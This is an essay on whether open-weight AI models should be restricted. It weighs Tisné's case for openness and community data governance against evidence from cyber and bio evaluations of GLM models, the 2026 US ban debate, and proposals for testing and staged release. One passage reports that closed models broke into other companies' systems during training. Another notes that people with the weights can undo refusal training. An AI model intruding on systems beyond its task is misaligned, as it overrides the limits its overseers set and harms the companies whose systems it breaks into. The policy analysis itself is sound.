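Tisné raised the problem when he moderated a discussion in Delhi. He said that, as he understands it, the Māori consider any information about their culture to be part of that culture. He said much depends on the right balance between open source components and more controlled governance of data. He asked two officials where that balance lies, and did not offer a rule of his own. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, suggested that living artists should be able to refuse the use of their work, and that trusted third parties should manage sensitive data such as health records. Beyond that she was unsure. Abhishek Singh wanted to decide case by case, according to whether the use serves the public and whether the people concerned benefit.

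Bdeir acknowledges that none of the grantees has fully solved the question of who owns the data, and says the point is to build the question into the projects. But a community needs an answer before anyone publishes its data, because it cannot get the data back afterwards. One workable arrangement is to publish the software and let each community decide what to do with its own recordings and texts. The Amazon project seems to be heading that way. This arrangement does not settle whether to publish the weights of a model trained on those recordings, a problem that Tisné's cancer example also raises.

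## How his arguments meet the case for restricting model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, just as a community cannot get back recordings it has published. This worries people who want to restrict some releases because people could deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological attacks.

### The argument for restriction

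The argument has four premises:

- Capable models can help people cause serious harm.
- People who have the weights can remove the safeguards.
- Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
- Nobody can withdraw a model after its release.

If all four are true, publishing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can still publish the harmless model next year but can do very little about the dangerous one after publishing it.

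The evidence for the first premise is strongest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

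The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on a simulated attack against a corporate network of about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

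AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not mean the gap has widened again. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and it did not know whether open models would repeat them.

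The biological risk is harder to judge from public evidence. When Tech Brew interviewed the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani for *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024), there was little evidence that open models added to the danger. The models have improved a great deal since then. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks.

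SaferAI's tests are also relevant to the second premise. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Training a model to refuse more would have limited effect because, according to AISI, people with the weights can often easily undo that training. A company that runs a closed model can also filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, but it loses these options once the model is on someone else's computer.

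People are already being harmed in the way the third premise describes. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who generate sexual images of children prefer open models. Offenders can run these models offline, where they are very unlikely to be detected.

Even some veterans of the open movement worry that releasing a model's weights is permanent. Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons, compared an open-weight model to "a bomb that you're making available for free" in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. His point is that there may be no way to make a dangerous model safe once it is released, though the comparison is much too strong for most models.

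Closed models are not safe by default either. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training in 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses one such incident, at Hugging Face, to argue against keeping AI closed. The incident is a good reason to test closed models too. But OpenAI could stop its own model and repair the safeguards, which Z.ai cannot do for every copy of GLM-5.2.

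### What a government could restrict

People often discuss restriction as if it meant a ban, but at least four policies are possible:

- A ban forbids a whole category of models, such as all Chinese ones, however capable each of them is.
- A capability threshold allows open release up to a certain level of dangerous ability and forbids it above that level.
- Staged release gives access to a few users first, then to more, and publishes the weights last, if at all.
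- Testing before release makes the developer measure the dangers first. It restricts nothing unless someone acts on the results.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) combines several of these. It proposes tiered release based on a risk assessment, along with investment in society's ability to cope with misuse.

The American debate of 2026 began with a proposed ban, the bluntest of the four. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which alarmed Washington because it came close to the best American models. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that officials were again considering a ban, though it would be almost impossible to enforce against files anyone can download. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists milder options, including procurement restrictions and security warnings.

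On 24 July, technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and let customers avoid depending on one provider. The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights after release, but said prohibition was not the right answer.

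Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That argument holds whatever his commercial interests. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable ones.

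The White House chose a weaker measure, a framework for voluntary testing before release, which it showed to AI companies on 4 August. Xinhua reports that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities and leaves out American open-weight models for now, though these may have to be tested later if their abilities increase sharply. Leaving them out is hard to reconcile with the argument for restriction, which is that testing matters most when a developer cannot correct a mistake after release.

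In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that the government had still not put the developers of Chinese models on its trade blacklist. Pressure on the models continued in other forms, however. In November, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described a plan to discourage American companies from using the models by making them disclose that use.

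Neither Current AI nor AI Collaborative is listed as a signatory of the letter. Only organisations signed, so Tisné could not have signed as an individual. He and Current AI have no known public position on the letter or the proposed ban. The letter presents open weights as a means to American leadership, which would fit poorly with Tisné's campaign for non-alignment, but this does not show why the two organisations are not on the list.

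An American ban would not bind Nigeria or Morocco, but two other measures that Amodei supports could affect them more. He wants to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. He says such training can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so if these measures worked, the models available for Tisné's shared stack would fall further behind, even if no government restricted their release.

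### What Tisné has said about safety

Tisné's known remarks on the case for restricting model weights are brief. In his February 2026 essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, he writes that how to direct AI development, "or rein in where needed", is one of the most important questions of the day, but he does not say where reining in is needed. He attributes the term "AI alignment" to the "AI safety" movement (the quotation marks are his) and does not discuss that movement's concerns.

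He also praises ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety tools, but as a rare example of good investment in open source. He asks which parts of the stack "should and can be open". The word "should" leaves room for keeping something closed because it is dangerous, but the considerations he goes on to discuss are cost, feasibility and dependence on foreign suppliers.

The essay does not mention dangerous capabilities or whether developers should ever withhold weights. No direct statement by Tisné on either subject is known, though he may have addressed them in his many talks and interviews.

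He has written much more about other kinds of harm. His examples involve insurers, employers, video services and public offices, all of which a court or regulator can find. His remedies, such as published assessments and penalties, depend on being able to find the organisation responsible. They would do little against an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model, so his work on accountability does not answer the risk of misuse.

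### The safety case for openness

Several people close to Tisné's work have argued that openness makes AI safer. In October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Mozilla and the Columbia University professor Camille François organised an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm. They included Ayah Bdeir and Anne Bouverot, who later became the French president's envoy for the Paris summit. Mozilla displays only 82 of the 1,821 signatories' names. Tisné's is not among them, but he may have signed.

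Scrutiny does expose faults. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who worries about criminal misuse of open models, conceded in the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. But releasing a fix helps less with open models than with ordinary open source software. When researchers find a hole in the software, the maintainers repair it and most users want the new version. The developer of an open model can also publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

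In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 45 experts in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, to work out what a safety agenda based on openness would contain. The French government co-sponsored the meeting as an official event before the Paris summit. Bdeir was in the twelve-person working group that prepared it. The participant list in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) does not include Tisné.

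The participants thought that companies define harm too narrowly and overlook harms such as unfair decisions about public benefits and the use of AI in war. They wanted better filters for harmful content, especially in languages other than English, and they wanted affected communities to have a say in how safety tools work. They also discussed AI agents, which take actions such as booking travel and can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

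Most of this agenda would help an organisation that wants to use AI responsibly. A hospital that runs an open model needs a good filter, and a small country may need one that works in its own language. But an attacker can leave the filter out, so the agenda addresses a different problem from the one that worries Amodei and AISI. A person could accept both the agenda and a capability threshold.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) grew partly out of this work and launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. Surman and Bdeir wrote in *ROOST*, a post about the launch, that many start-ups, non-profits and governments lack even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. ROOST builds such tools and gives them away, with help from engineers. One of its aims is to remove child sexual abuse material from training data as well as from models. That could also reduce deliberate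 misuse, because the removal happens before anyone can download the weights.

The idea that open tools are part of safety work has support beyond the open source movement. According to the OECD, the UK AI Security Institute co-hosted a session on such tools with ROOST and Mozilla at the Delhi summit. The institute's cyber tests supply much of the evidence for restricting weights, but it also says its own safety research sometimes needs access to them.

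The July 2026 letter also makes the stronger claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses first. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a defender can often repair a weakness as quickly as an attacker can exploit it. But in Epoch AI's Firefox test, the fixes already existed, and the danger came from the delay before users received them. In biology, the delay could be far longer. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years.

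### The same permanence, for better and worse

In June 2026, an American export-control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's closed models based on users' nationality. Anthropic could not apply such a rule to a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web reported. The shutdown is a strong example of what Tisné fears, that a few foreign decisions can deprive a country of AI. Such an order could not have switched off a model that a ministry had already downloaded.

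Nobody can switch off a model that a government has downloaded, and the same would be true of a dangerous model downloaded by a criminal group. A ministry runs its own copy partly so that no foreign company sees its citizens' questions, and the group would get the same privacy. If a model is open in Tisné's sense, he cannot reserve this permanence and privacy for governments.

How much this matters depends on the model. It is hard to think what an attacker would do with the cassava model that East African farmers run on their phones. GLM-5.3 can write software for a ministry and attack the browser on the ministry's computers. The four policies would treat them very differently:

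| Policy | Cassava model | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | No effect, unless its developers built it on a Chinese model | Unlawful to use where the ban applies, but still easy to download |
| Capability threshold | Free to publish | Withheld if its cyber abilities are above the limit |
| Staged release | No reason to delay it | Weights published later, after defenders have had access |
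| Testing before release | Exempt, if less capable models are | Depends on the results and on who can act on them |

GLM-5.3 is already public, so that column can apply only to future models like it. A threshold would interfere little with Tisné's aims at first. He argues that most public services do not need frontier models, and Current AI built Alpha Chat on Apertus, which was not among the models AISI tested as possible leaders in cyber ability.

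In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A threshold fixed at one level of ability would therefore eventually cover the cheap models that ministries want to run on their own servers. Raising it each year would avoid this but permit dangers that people had earlier thought unacceptable.

Separating dangerous abilities from useful ones would resolve the conflict. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If developers could publish a model that is good at tax law but poor at virology, Tisné would lose almost nothing he wants from open models. Cybersecurity looks harder, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack.

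### Whether both sides could be satisfied

Much of the argument about particular releases is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. This is a sensible test, and the cassava model passes it easily. For a frontier model, the result depends on which models it is compared with. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Compared with those closed models, it added no new ability, but it did let people use a high level of ability without safeguards.

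Comparing each open model only to the last one has a further problem. Each step may look small, but after five of them people could have an ability that no government would have agreed to release all at once. A fairer comparison would set the combined effect of several releases against what an attacker could do through closed services with working safeguards.

Defenders currently get some months of warning because open-weight developers happen to be behind, but the next Kimi model could arrive without any. Staged release would make the delay deliberate. The countries Tisné addresses would then have to use older models or depend on closed services for longer, which they could probably accept for six months. But a delay helps only if defenders can finish their work in time, and Amodei's biological example suggests that they sometimes can't.

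Testing would also need cooperation from competitors. The Centre for Future Generations notes in an analysis of open-weight safety that within weeks of one carefully evaluated open release, DeepSeek and Alibaba responded with models of similar ability but without comparable evaluations. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Tisné wants middle powers to find new forms of cooperation on AI, and shared testing could be one of them. If Washington alone did the testing, it would have the kind of power over other countries' AI that he objects to. The UK, a middle power by his definition, already has an institute that can do the testing.

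Public investment in defences is the easiest measure for both sides to accept. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is too late to keep powerful cyber abilities away from attackers, so organisations should prepare. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to build defences against misuse while reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers. Tisné's complaint about underfunded open source also supports such investment, because an attacker with a capable model may find unrepaired flaws in neglected components.

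Tisné's ideas about data suggest a way to share models too dangerous to publish, though he has not proposed it. A group of middle powers could hold a model's weights on secure servers under joint control, as a data trust would hold patients' records, and let each member adapt the model for its public services. No single foreign company could then switch it off, and the group could monitor use and withdraw access. The model would not be open by Tisné's definition. Its developer would have to agree to hand over the weights, and the group would have to protect them from theft, since a stolen copy, like a published one, could not be recalled.
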